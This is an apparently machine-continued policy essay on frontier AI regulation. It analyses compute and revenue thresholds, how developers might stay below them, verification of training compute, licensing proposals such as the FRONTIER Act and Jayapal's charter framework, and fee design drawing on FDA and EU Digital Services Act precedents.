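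A threshold set in dollars loosens as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a law covers runs that cost at least $100 million, and 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost $140 million in the cloud when it passes. If the price then halves, the same run costs $70 million and is no longer covered, and a developer can use about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations before reaching the threshold. This suits a legislature that wants to cover only the biggest spenders of the day, but it is a drawback if the legislature is worried about a fixed level of capability.

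Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill put broad duties on large models without being specific enough (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendment replaced the compute-cost test for large developers with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, Hochul wanted the new test so that the two states would share a benchmark. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*).

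Revenue is easy to check, because accountants already check it, and few companies would turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework. But it doesn't show what a company is building. By the spring of 2025, the AI company Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion without selling a product. If such a company trained a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and kept it in-house, it would have no revenue and would not need a safety framework. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), it would not have to publish a report on the model either, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others. It would mainly have to report serious incidents.

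State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 at the end of October 2026, partly to close this gap. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years, whether or not they have released a product. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that the bill would impose daily fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill would also regulate compute directly, by letting state officials limit how much a developer uses for training and automated research. New York's two-year legislative session ends in December, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

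### Stopping just below the line

Suppose a government charges $20 million for any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a developer is planning a run of 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If the last 5 per cent is worth less than $20 million after compute costs, the developer stops just below the threshold and avoids the fee. The last few per cent are often worth much less than that, because a developer that plans well keeps training until more compute would barely pay for itself.

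If profit varies smoothly with the size of the run, the loss from shrinking a run below its planned size grows roughly with the square of the cut. Suppose a cut of 5 per cent of 10<sup>26</sup> loses $5 million, so a cut of 10 per cent loses $20 million. Developers would then shrink almost every run planned between 1 and 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> to the threshold to avoid the charge. A developer planning 1.12 × 10<sup>26</sup> would lose about $29 million by doing so, so it would keep its planned size and pay the charge.

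Economists call such a jump in the charge a notch. The government could instead let the charge rise gradually from zero. Suppose 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost $200 million, and the developer pays a 20 per cent surcharge only on compute above the threshold. Each extra 1 per cent of 10<sup>26</sup> then costs $2 million plus a $400,000 surcharge. The developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations saves $400,000 in surcharge by cutting the last 1 per cent and gives up $200,000 of profit. A second cut would save another $400,000 but lose $600,000 of profit, so the developer stops at 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

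| Planned run (× 10<sup>26</sup>) | With a flat $20 million charge | With a 20 per cent surcharge above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | Trains 1.00, pays nothing | Trains 1.04, pays $1.6 million |
| 1.12 | Trains 1.12, pays $20 million | Trains 1.11, pays $4.4 million |
| 2.00 | Trains 2.00, pays $20 million | Trains 1.99, pays $39.6 million |

The flat charge matters most to developers near the threshold, and getting them to train just below it improves safety only slightly. In the race model described earlier, with an exponent of 0.5, cutting a run from 1.05 to 1.00 × 10<sup>26</sup> lowers performance by only about 2.4 per cent. If safety duties start at the same threshold, the developer avoids all of them with a model that is almost as capable.

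The present laws probably give developers little reason to keep their models below the threshold. A framework and a few reports cost far less than $20 million, and a developer that gives up capability may lose customers to a rival. A heavier duty would give developers more reason to stay below it. If a law required developers to spend 25 per cent of their compute on safety once a model reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a company with $1 billion of compute could keep up to $250 million of it for other uses by keeping every model below that level.

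### Companies near other legal lines

Many French labour laws used to apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. These laws required, for example, a works council and a formal plan before large layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied records of all French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it dropped abruptly at 50 employees, with more than twice as many manufacturers reporting 49 employees as 50. By fitting an economic model to the full range of firm sizes, they estimated that the duties cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Because French wages adjust slowly, they put the total loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP.

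Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) compared the headcounts that French companies reported on their tax returns with payroll records, and found a much weaker drop at 50 employees in the payroll data. Apparently some companies stayed below 50, while others only reported that they had. A compute threshold could similarly lead some developers to do smaller training runs and others to report lower estimates of the compute they used. An official who saw only the developers' own totals could not tell which had happened.

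American banks faced a similar threshold after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which imposed extra supervision and annual stress tests on banks with more than $10 billion of assets. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) estimated the cost of such rules by measuring whether an unusual number of banks stayed just below the thresholds. A bank that gives up profitable growth to avoid a rule reveals how much it expects the rule to cost. The estimated costs were substantial, but significantly lower than the banks had claimed. Regulators could use the same method to check AI developers' claims about compliance costs, if enough developers were near the threshold.

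Some banks reduce their size only for the day on which regulators measure it. Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in the Repo Market*, used daily records of the repo market, where banks borrow cash overnight against securities. He found that banks from outside the United States cut this borrowing by an average of $170 billion at the end of each quarter, about a tenth of the market, and then resumed it. Many of their home regulators checked debt at the end of the quarter, whereas American banks had to report averages. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found that the most systemically important banks also reduced several activities at year-end, which lowered the extra capital they had to hold.

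AI developers may be able to avoid part of any charge or duty that depends on a snapshot of their compute. If a government taxed the chips a company controlled on 31 December, the company could lease some to a partner for the last week of the year. A cumulative count of training operations doesn't depend on a single date, and taxing the average number of chips controlled over the year would remove most of the gain from such a lease.

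The French and American examples show that companies respond to legal thresholds, but we can't infer from them how strongly AI developers would respond. A leading AI developer usually has far more to gain from a better model than a company with 49 employees has to lose by postponing one hire. We also can't look for a gap in the distribution of very large training runs, because there are too few of them and too little is published about them.

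### When compute misses the danger

Compute is a measurable proxy for the danger a regulator cares about, but it is misspecified if it leaves out other things that make a model dangerous. In the race model, with the exponent at 0.5, an AI model trained with 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations performs as well as one trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> if its developer's productivity, B, is 58 per cent higher. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations covers only the model trained with more compute.

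The gap widens as algorithms improve, even if nobody tries to avoid the law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated from results published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in September 2025 with about 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> two years later. The second model would fall well below California's threshold but still slightly above the EU's.

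A developer can also use less compute to train a model and more to run it. For example, it can have the model reason for longer, or produce a hundred answers and keep the best. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) found techniques that could cut training compute by about 90% on some tasks, in exchange for much more compute when the model is used. The EU, California and New York laws count only training compute. The problem has already appeared in practice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older and generally weaker GPT-4.5. OpenAI had commercial reasons, since it was getting better returns from later stages of training than from a bigger first stage.

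Distillation is another way to get a strong model with a low compute count. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then uses its answers to train a smaller "student". New York's original bill covered students that cost more than $5 million to train from a frontier model, but the amended text contains no such clause. A company that trained its own teacher remains a frontier developer, so it still has to report incidents with the teacher, but the student can fall outside the law. So can a rival that buys access to the teacher and trains its own student on the answers. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes the compute used to generate artificial training data in a model's total, but leaves unclear whether the compute used to train the teacher also counts.

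California's and New York's definitions count a training run that is split into parts as a single total, because they add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. If a company trains a model with 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, stops, and resumes with another 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, both parts count. A developer also cannot omit those later stages, which now account for much of the progress in AI. The definitions are weaker when two companies divide the work. The finished model is above the threshold, but a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of compute on it, and neither company has used more than 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The laws add up the revenue of affiliated companies but do not mention adding up their compute. A court might treat an obvious split between two subsidiaries as a sham, but it would have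 more trouble doing so if one independent company sold a half-trained model to another.

A developer could also train four specialised models with 0.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations each and have them work together. Because the threshold applies to each model separately, the combined system could use 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations without crossing it. How well this would replace one large model depends on the task.

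Dangerous changes may need almost no compute. The researchers who removed the safety features from Llama 2 Chat for $200 added no noticeable amount to the model's total compute, so no compute threshold would have caught the change. The American state laws also apply only to models trained on broad data for general use, so a model that specialises in designing viruses is exempt whatever its size. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which introduced the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in American policy, set a separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for biological models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

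Most of these techniques also save money or improve the product, so developers would use them without any law. A threshold adds a little to an already strong incentive. In one respect, this is worse for the regulator than deliberate evasion, because punishing evaders would not bring the efficient models back above the threshold.

### Checking the count

An inspector can estimate a training run from the chips:

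operations = number of chips × maximum speed × share of that speed achieved × time

A developer can estimate the compute used in training from its hardware. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform up to 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 60 days, perform about 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The developer can also make an estimate from the model. For a standard language model, this is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens give 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If the two estimates are far apart, an inspector can ask the developer why.

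Neither estimate is precise enough to settle a close case. If the chips in the example worked at 38 per cent of their maximum speed instead of 40, the total would be 0.98 × 10<sup>26</sup>, below the threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models allow estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a developer that had used 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could report 0.95 × 10<sup>25</sup> and be within the permitted margin. With a $20 million notch, such an error could make a difference of the full amount. Under the 20 per cent surcharge, an error of 1 per cent of 10<sup>26</sup> near the threshold would change the bill by only $400,000, so the parties would have less reason to dispute the estimate.

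A cloud provider can confirm part of the compute calculation. It knows which customer rented the chips, how many and for how long, and it can measure how heavily they were used and how much data passed between them. Thousands of chips that exchange data constantly for weeks are probably training one large model. But the provider usually can't see the algorithms or the training data, or tell whether a job continues training a model that the customer began elsewhere. A developer could also split a run between two providers so that each sees only a run below the threshold, and someone would have to combine their records to find the total. When a developer runs its own data centres, as Google does, no outside provider can confirm the figures.

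Records of chip sales cover those data centres too. They give an upper limit on how much computation a company can perform with the chips it owns. They do not show whether the chips trained a model, served customers or stood idle, and they become unreliable when owners resell or rent out the chips. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, and the US Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips through foreign data centres. Location checks help against smuggling, but a developer can still use chips in their declared location for an unreported training run.

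*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a more direct check. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep a log of how it trained each model. Inspectors would read the records from a sample of chips and check whether the logged training produced those models. They could then detect a large unreported run without watching every chip. The scheme needs trustworthy chips and a register of who has them, so a government could not introduce it quickly. Even if it worked perfectly, it would verify only the amount of compute used, which is an imperfect measure of a model's danger.

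Lawmakers' choice of threshold should depend partly on whether outsiders can verify it. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, and must by law prefer ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A test of dangerous capabilities would be closer to the real concern, but developers can't apply it before training because the model doesn't exist yet. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but it is harder for outsiders to verify.

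### Moving the line

How a legislature should update a compute threshold depends on which models it wants to cover. If it wants to cover all models above a fixed level of capability, it should lower the threshold every year or two, because better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute. If it wants to cover only the most advanced models, it should raise the threshold as developers build bigger ones. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the law's definitions at the frontier. In the same law, the legislature found that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and left them to later legislation.

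The EU has the opposite difficulty, because more and more models are reaching its threshold. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations within months, and that experts and EU governments had called for an update. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the year's priorities, but the Commission had not committed to a change when Bertuzzi wrote. In October the investor David Sacks made a similar complaint about an American draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic, arguing that its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley's start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches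 Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

A higher threshold would spare start-ups, but it would also exempt models as capable as the ones that worried lawmakers in 2023. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the older models proved dangerous, which the compute used to train them doesn't show. Frequent changes to the threshold also affect when developers train models. A developer that expects a higher threshold in January may postpone a run until then, and one that expects a lower threshold may hurry, which a safety law should not encourage.

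### Triggers based on the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose placing duties on companies instead of models, with total spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. They argue that many of the risks depend on how the whole company operates, including its security, its internal use of unfinished models and its handling of research secrets. A company-based rule would cover all of these, and the difference between a model that took 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and one that took 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> would matter much less.

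A trigger based on spending handles most of the ways developers can get around a compute count. A developer that splits a run, distils a model or moves compute from training to use still has to pay for the work, and all of that spending counts. A company with a research budget of several billion dollars cannot cut its spending below $1 billion over three years and remain competitive. The RAISE Act 2.0 partly takes this approach, but it covers only companies that develop frontier models, so it also keeps a definition of those models.

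Basing the threshold on spending instead of compute would not end clustering, since the French firms and American banks were responding to measures of company size. There would be less of it because few AI developers are likely to have three-year budgets near $1 billion, whereas thousands of French firms had around 50 employees. Developers near the threshold could delay a purchase of chips, have a partner buy them, or book researchers' salaries under another product. The state would need accounting rules for AI development, and the shared budgets of a large technology group would be hard to divide.

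The most serious gap in a spending trigger is that it would miss small, efficient developers such as DeepSeek, possibly for years. It would also miss companies that start from somebody else's published model, which can spend far less still. A much lower trigger would catch more of these developers, but also many companies whose models are harmless. The EU's rule handles this case better because the Commission can designate a capable model at any level of compute, provided that somebody has tested the model and noticed its capabilities.

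## Does a licence, or its fee, change how a developer behaves?

A law can require the developers it covers to hold a licence. Getting one takes money and time, which may keep new companies out. The regulator can withdraw a licence, and that threat can outweigh a very large gain from cutting corners. The licence fee is usually too small to matter to a big developer, but it pays for inspectors, who may catch more misconduct.

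### What a developer could lose

Suppose a developer can save $500 million by skipping a long round of tests and releasing a model early. If the only penalty is a $3 million fine that it is certain to pay, it skips the tests and is still $497 million better off. Now suppose it could lose a licence worth $50 billion instead. A 1 per cent chance of losing the licence costs it $500 million on average, so any higher chance deters it. The $3 million fine is the maximum for each later violation under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

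The regulator has to discover the misconduct and then decide to withdraw the licence, so the threat works if

chance of discovery × chance of withdrawal after discovery × value of the licence > gain from cutting corners

Suppose a developer would save $500 million by skipping tests, and its licence is worth $50 billion. If the regulator discovers a quarter of such cases and withdraws the licence in one of every 50 it discovers, the developer has a 0.5 per cent chance of losing its licence. Its expected loss is $250 million, so it skips the tests. If a $10 million fee then pays for enough inspectors to raise the chance of discovery to 60 per cent, the chance of losing the licence rises to 1.2 per cent and the expected loss to $600 million, so the developer runs the tests. The fee changes the decision by paying for inspectors, since $10 million would not by itself influence a $500 million choice.

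A licence is worth what the company expects to earn with it, minus what it could earn without it, for instance by moving abroad or renting out its chips. Competition lowers this value. If new rivals halved the value to $25 billion, the chance of losing the licence would have to exceed 2 per cent. A government that issues few licences therefore gives each holder more reason to be careful, but it does so by protecting holders from competitors.

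A company with little to lose is harder to deter. A developer that has fallen behind might hold a licence worth only $300 million, and cutting corners could leave it $200 million better off even if it were certain to lose the licence. It may also be the most tempted to cut corners, to catch up. Managers can have less at stake than their company, for example if they expect to sell their shares before anybody discovers the problem. Withdrawing the licence also adds no penalty if a disaster has already bankrupted the developer. The regulator has to find the misconduct before it does serious harm, so its inspectors need access to models that the developer hasn't released.

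### Would a government withdraw the licence?

A government would hesitate to shut down a company on which hospitals, banks and software firms depend. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer said in September 2026 that more than a billion people regularly used the company's products (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If developers believe that no government would cut off so many people, the chance of withdrawal in the formula is close to zero, and the $50 billion no longer matters. A developer could even protect itself against withdrawal by making more customers depend on its products.

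There is a precedent in accounting, where a court convicted the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice in the Enron affair. The firm had to stop auditing public companies and collapsed. Three years later KPMG, one of the four remaining large audit firms, admitted that it had helped clients evade taxes. Prosecutors accepted $456 million and promises of reform instead of seeking a conviction, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another firm.

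The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, makes a ban very difficult. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, a platform essentially has to refuse to remove illegal content before it can be banned, and a court has to be involved. The European Commission can more easily impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $3 billion, so a one-in-six chance of paying it would cancel out the $500 million gain. That is a much higher chance than 1 per cent, but governments are much more willing to fine a company than to close it. However, they rarely impose the maximum fine. The Commission's first fine under the Act, against the social network X in December 2025, was €120 million.

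A temporary suspension is another punishment that a government might actually use. Under the American FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent risk of catastrophe. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order on a fresh finding. Suppose a licence worth $50 billion earns $5 billion a year. Suspending the whole business for 90 days would cost about $1.2 billion, and a 41 per cent chance of such a suspension would deter the developer. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed there.

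These orders would not punish every developer that cuts corners, however. They depend on the danger of the model, and the Secretary would have to lift an order once the risk had passed. A developer that skipped its tests would lose nothing if its model turned out not to be dangerous. A licensing law could address this by letting the regulator withdraw permission to train new models while the company keeps serving its existing ones. That would hurt a developer in a race without cutting off a billion users, so developers would have more reason to believe the threat.

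### Licensing proposals in the United States

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a licensing framework that September. Under it, an independent body would have licensed developers of advanced general-purpose models and of AI for risky uses such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have had to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. Congress never enacted the framework, and in 2025 Altman warned senators against requiring government approval before release.

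Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, revived the idea on 1 October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, which is still a framework rather than a bill. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, while smaller ones would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees. High-risk systems would have to prove their safety in government test facilities before release, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The framework also covers matters well beyond safety testing, including union recognition and a ban on owning both AI systems and AI infrastructure.

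Charters would need reapproval every ten years. This makes it easier for a government to end one, because it only has to decline to renew it, but the threat is distant. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, losing $50 billion in ten years is like losing about $19 billion today, so the chance of refusal would have to exceed 2.6 per cent to outweigh a gain of $500 million now. Ten years is also much longer than the life of any current AI model. Congress would also vote on each large company, and a developer might find it easier to win votes by promising jobs in the right districts than by improving its safety work.

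The framework does not define "AI company", so nobody can tell how many businesses would need a charter. Broadband Breakfast quotes Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who supports the framework because banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms before they do business.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead license the companies that assess developers. A "very large" developer would have to hire one of these independent verification organisations, which would examine its safety practices continuously and report to the government at least every six months. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks. It could keep the licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed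 to carry out.

This applies the threat of licence withdrawal to the assessor. Suppose its licence is worth $200 million and a developer's contract brings in $20 million. The assessor has no reason to write a lenient report to keep the contract if doing so carries more than a 10 per cent chance of losing the licence. The government could also carry out the threat more easily, because closing an assessor would not take any chatbot offline. This would be harder in the first years if only two or three organisations had licences and every large developer depended on them. Developers would also choose their own assessor and could look for a lenient one. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and annual reports to Congress on whether the assessors are independent of the AI industry.

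The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours this arrangement because it uses the industry's own specialists and lets them compete. The Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria and intervene only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill establishes the responsible official, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in a single line of its definitions, but gives that official a long list of rules to write. An earlier draft, from June 2026, was more specific about funding. According to Roll Call, it would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, plus the revenue from licensing assessors.

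Large developers would also have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model, much as they would for a licence. The statement would contain only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer with dangerous plans could complete it as easily as any other. The fee would cover only the cost of running the register, and a developer that failed to file or pay would owe $10,000 a day.

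| Proposal or law | Who needs permission | Does it depend on safety? | Who pays the fee | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Developers of advanced or high-risk AI | Yes | Not specified | Never enacted |
| National AI Charter Act | AI companies | Yes | Charter holders | Framework, no bill yet |
| FRONTIER Act, assessors | Verification organisations | On the quality of their methods and their independence | Not settled in the July bill's main licensing rules | In committee, under revision |
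| FRONTIER Act, developers | Large developers, who must register | No | Large developers | In committee, under revision |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, who must register | No | Large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Saxena reported in September that the FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had not had a hearing. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the new majority will have to introduce any licensing scheme again.

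### Objections to licensing

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that the approval regulation used for medicines, if applied simplistically, suits frontier AI poorly. Under approval regulation, a company has to run certain experiments on a product, and the government decides whether to permit it based partly on the results. Carpenter is a political scientist who has written extensively about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

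One reason they give is that the product is hard to define. A pill has the same ingredients years after its approval, whereas a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools within days. If every change needs approval, the regulator will have an enormous backlog, but if none does, people will soon be using something the regulator never examined. Responsibility is also spread over many companies, since one may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell the finished service.

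Carpenter and Ezell also stress that nobody can list all the ways AI might cause harm, let alone give each a probability. Even for a known danger, testing helps less than it does with drugs. If 3,000 independent tests produce no failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. For a model that answers a billion questions, that still allows up to a million failures. Criminals make the problem worse by searching for questions that testers missed. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation permanently, and they expect regulators to learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests.

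*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and recommends seriously considering approval regulation for frontier AI. But it also sets out groundwork that governments should pursue before applying it, so the disagreement is partly about how soon regulators could be ready.

Other critics worry that licences protect the companies that already have them. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some executives who call for regulation would profit from a government-backed cartel protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen has his own interest in the outcome because he has invested heavily in AI start-ups, but he could still be right about the established companies. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that as training gets cheaper, more people will be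 able to build capable models without a licence, so the law would restrict honest competitors but not criminals.

A fixed cost weighs more on small companies. Suppose a licence costs $50 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with $50 billion, and 10 per cent for one with $500 million. A threshold can exempt start-ups, but they face the same cost once they grow past it. Developers training frontier models already spend so much on chips that another $50 million would stop few of them.

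The wait for approval could be a bigger barrier to start-ups than the licence fee. A start-up that spends $30 million a month and has nothing to sell until the regulator approves its first model loses $360 million if approval takes a year. An established developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits. Legislators who want to admit newcomers therefore need to ensure that the regulator has enough staff to decide quickly.

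It is also unclear whether easy entry makes AI safer. In Gan's model of racing developers, discussed earlier, the risk of a catastrophe rose with the number of competitors. A licence that kept out a fourth developer might reduce the danger, but it would also leave the other three with more power. That trade-off is a political choice, and it should be made openly rather than implicitly through a fee schedule.

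### How to set the fee

Suppose an AI office costs $50 million a year. This is roughly what the European Commission spent in 2025 on supervising the largest online platforms and search engines (€42.56 million, according to its 2026 *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*). Five developers share the cost. Four each have $50 billion in annual revenue and use 100 units of compute, and the fifth has $500 million in revenue and uses 20 units.

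| Fee design | Each large developer pays | The small developer pays | Share of the small developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $10 million | $10 million | 2 per cent |
| In proportion to compute | $11.9 million | $2.4 million | 0.5 per cent |
| In proportion to revenue | $12.5 million | $125,000 | 0.025 per cent |

A flat fee is the simplest, but it discourages small developers most. A fee based on revenue hardly affects them, but, like New York's revenue threshold, it misses a well-funded company that has no product yet. A fee based on compute would reach that company, if the regulator could verify the company's compute figures.

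None of these fees would change how a large developer trains or tests its models. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $10 million about every 80 minutes, and even a $100 million fee would be about 0.15 per cent of its annual revenue.

A regulator could try to give the fee more influence by lowering it for developers with good safety records. If it halved the revenue-based fee for the best record and raised it by half for the worst, a large developer would pay $6.2 million with the best record and $18.7 million with the worst. The developer might hire some more testers to save that $12.5 million, but it would not give up a $500 million saving. A discount large enough to change that decision would have to exceed $500 million, at least ten times the office's entire budget. The payment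 would then no longer be a cost-recovery fee, and lawmakers would have to justify it as a tax. The regulator would also have to measure safety records carefully, because a discount for few reported incidents gives developers a reason to report fewer.

A cost-recovery fee should therefore recover the regulator's costs. Its design matters mainly for fairness between the companies and for what the regulator can do with the money.

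### What drug companies bought with their fees

American drug companies have helped pay for the FDA's reviews since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians, reports that the fee for a new application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.37 million in 2016. Companies also paid annual fees of $144,450 for each approved product and $585,200 for each factory.

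Drug companies had good reason to agree to the fee, because waiting for approval cost them more. The median approval time for a new drug was 29 months in 1987 and fell to 17 within two years of the Act. If a drug will earn $1 billion a year, selling it 12 months earlier is worth far more than the fee. Faster approval also benefited patients who needed the new medicines.

In return for their fees, the companies received commitments from the FDA as well as extra reviewers. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA sets out its commitments in a letter. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* lists some from a recent letter, including more than 200 new staff, new kinds of early meetings with companies, and greater use of evidence from everyday medical practice. Over six of these agreements, reviews became faster, drugs needed fewer rounds of review, and the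 agency and the industry became more cooperative. Cooperation can help officials understand a product, but it can also make them reluctant to reject it.

The share of reviewed drugs that the FDA eventually approved rose from 60 per cent in the early 1990s to 80 per cent by 2000. This might mean that standards fell, or equally that companies submitted better applications after talking to the agency earlier. The approval figures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

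Evidence on what happened after approval is mixed. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before the review deadlines that came with the fees were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access under the Act had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and put the loss from drugs later withdrawn from the market at 56,000 years at most.

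*How safe are new drugs?* examined Canada, which introduced drug review fees in the 1990s. Of the drugs approved between 1990 and 2009, 4.2 per cent later left the market, and this share did not differ between the four five-year periods. But reports of harmful reactions rose by 799 per cent from 1998 to 2011, while prescriptions rose by 107 per cent. If better monitoring was catching more problems and the share of withdrawals stayed the same, reviews before approval may have become less strict. The study could not test this explanation or separate the effect of fees from that of other changes.

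The deadline study suggests that a fee's effect on safety depends on the promises attached to it. An AI regulator that used its fees to hire more testers could decide faster without examining less. If it promised developers a decision within 30 days in return for their fees, it would have a reason to stop looking when time ran out. A rushed approval could also do more harm than it would with medicines. A harmful drug usually injures only the people who take it, and the FDA can have it taken off the shelves, whereas nobody can recall a model whose files are already on thousands of private computers.

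### Europe's fee on large platforms

The EU charges companies for supervision without negotiating performance targets with them. Under the Digital Services Act, every provider of a very large platform or search engine, meaning one with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, pays the Commission an annual fee. The rules matter to AI developers because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated and had a reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

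The formula has three steps. The European Commission first divides its estimated costs for the next year by the number of designated services, allowing for services that joined during the year. It then adjusts each service's basic amount in proportion to its number of users. Finally, it applies a ceiling of 0.05 per cent of the provider's worldwide net income in the previous year, as its draft rules set out (European Commission, 2023).

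Suppose supervision costs €48 million and there are 24 services, so that the basic amount is €2 million. A service with twice the average number of users would pay €4 million. If its owner had made a profit of only €1 billion, the ceiling would cut the fee to €500,000. If the owner had made no profit, the service would pay nothing, however many users it had. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has complained that profitable companies therefore pay for the supervision of others. The ceiling makes the fee an especially poor way to raise money from AI developers, because a company can spend tens of billions on compute and report a loss. If OpenAI reported a loss, it would pay no fee, despite its 159 million European users.

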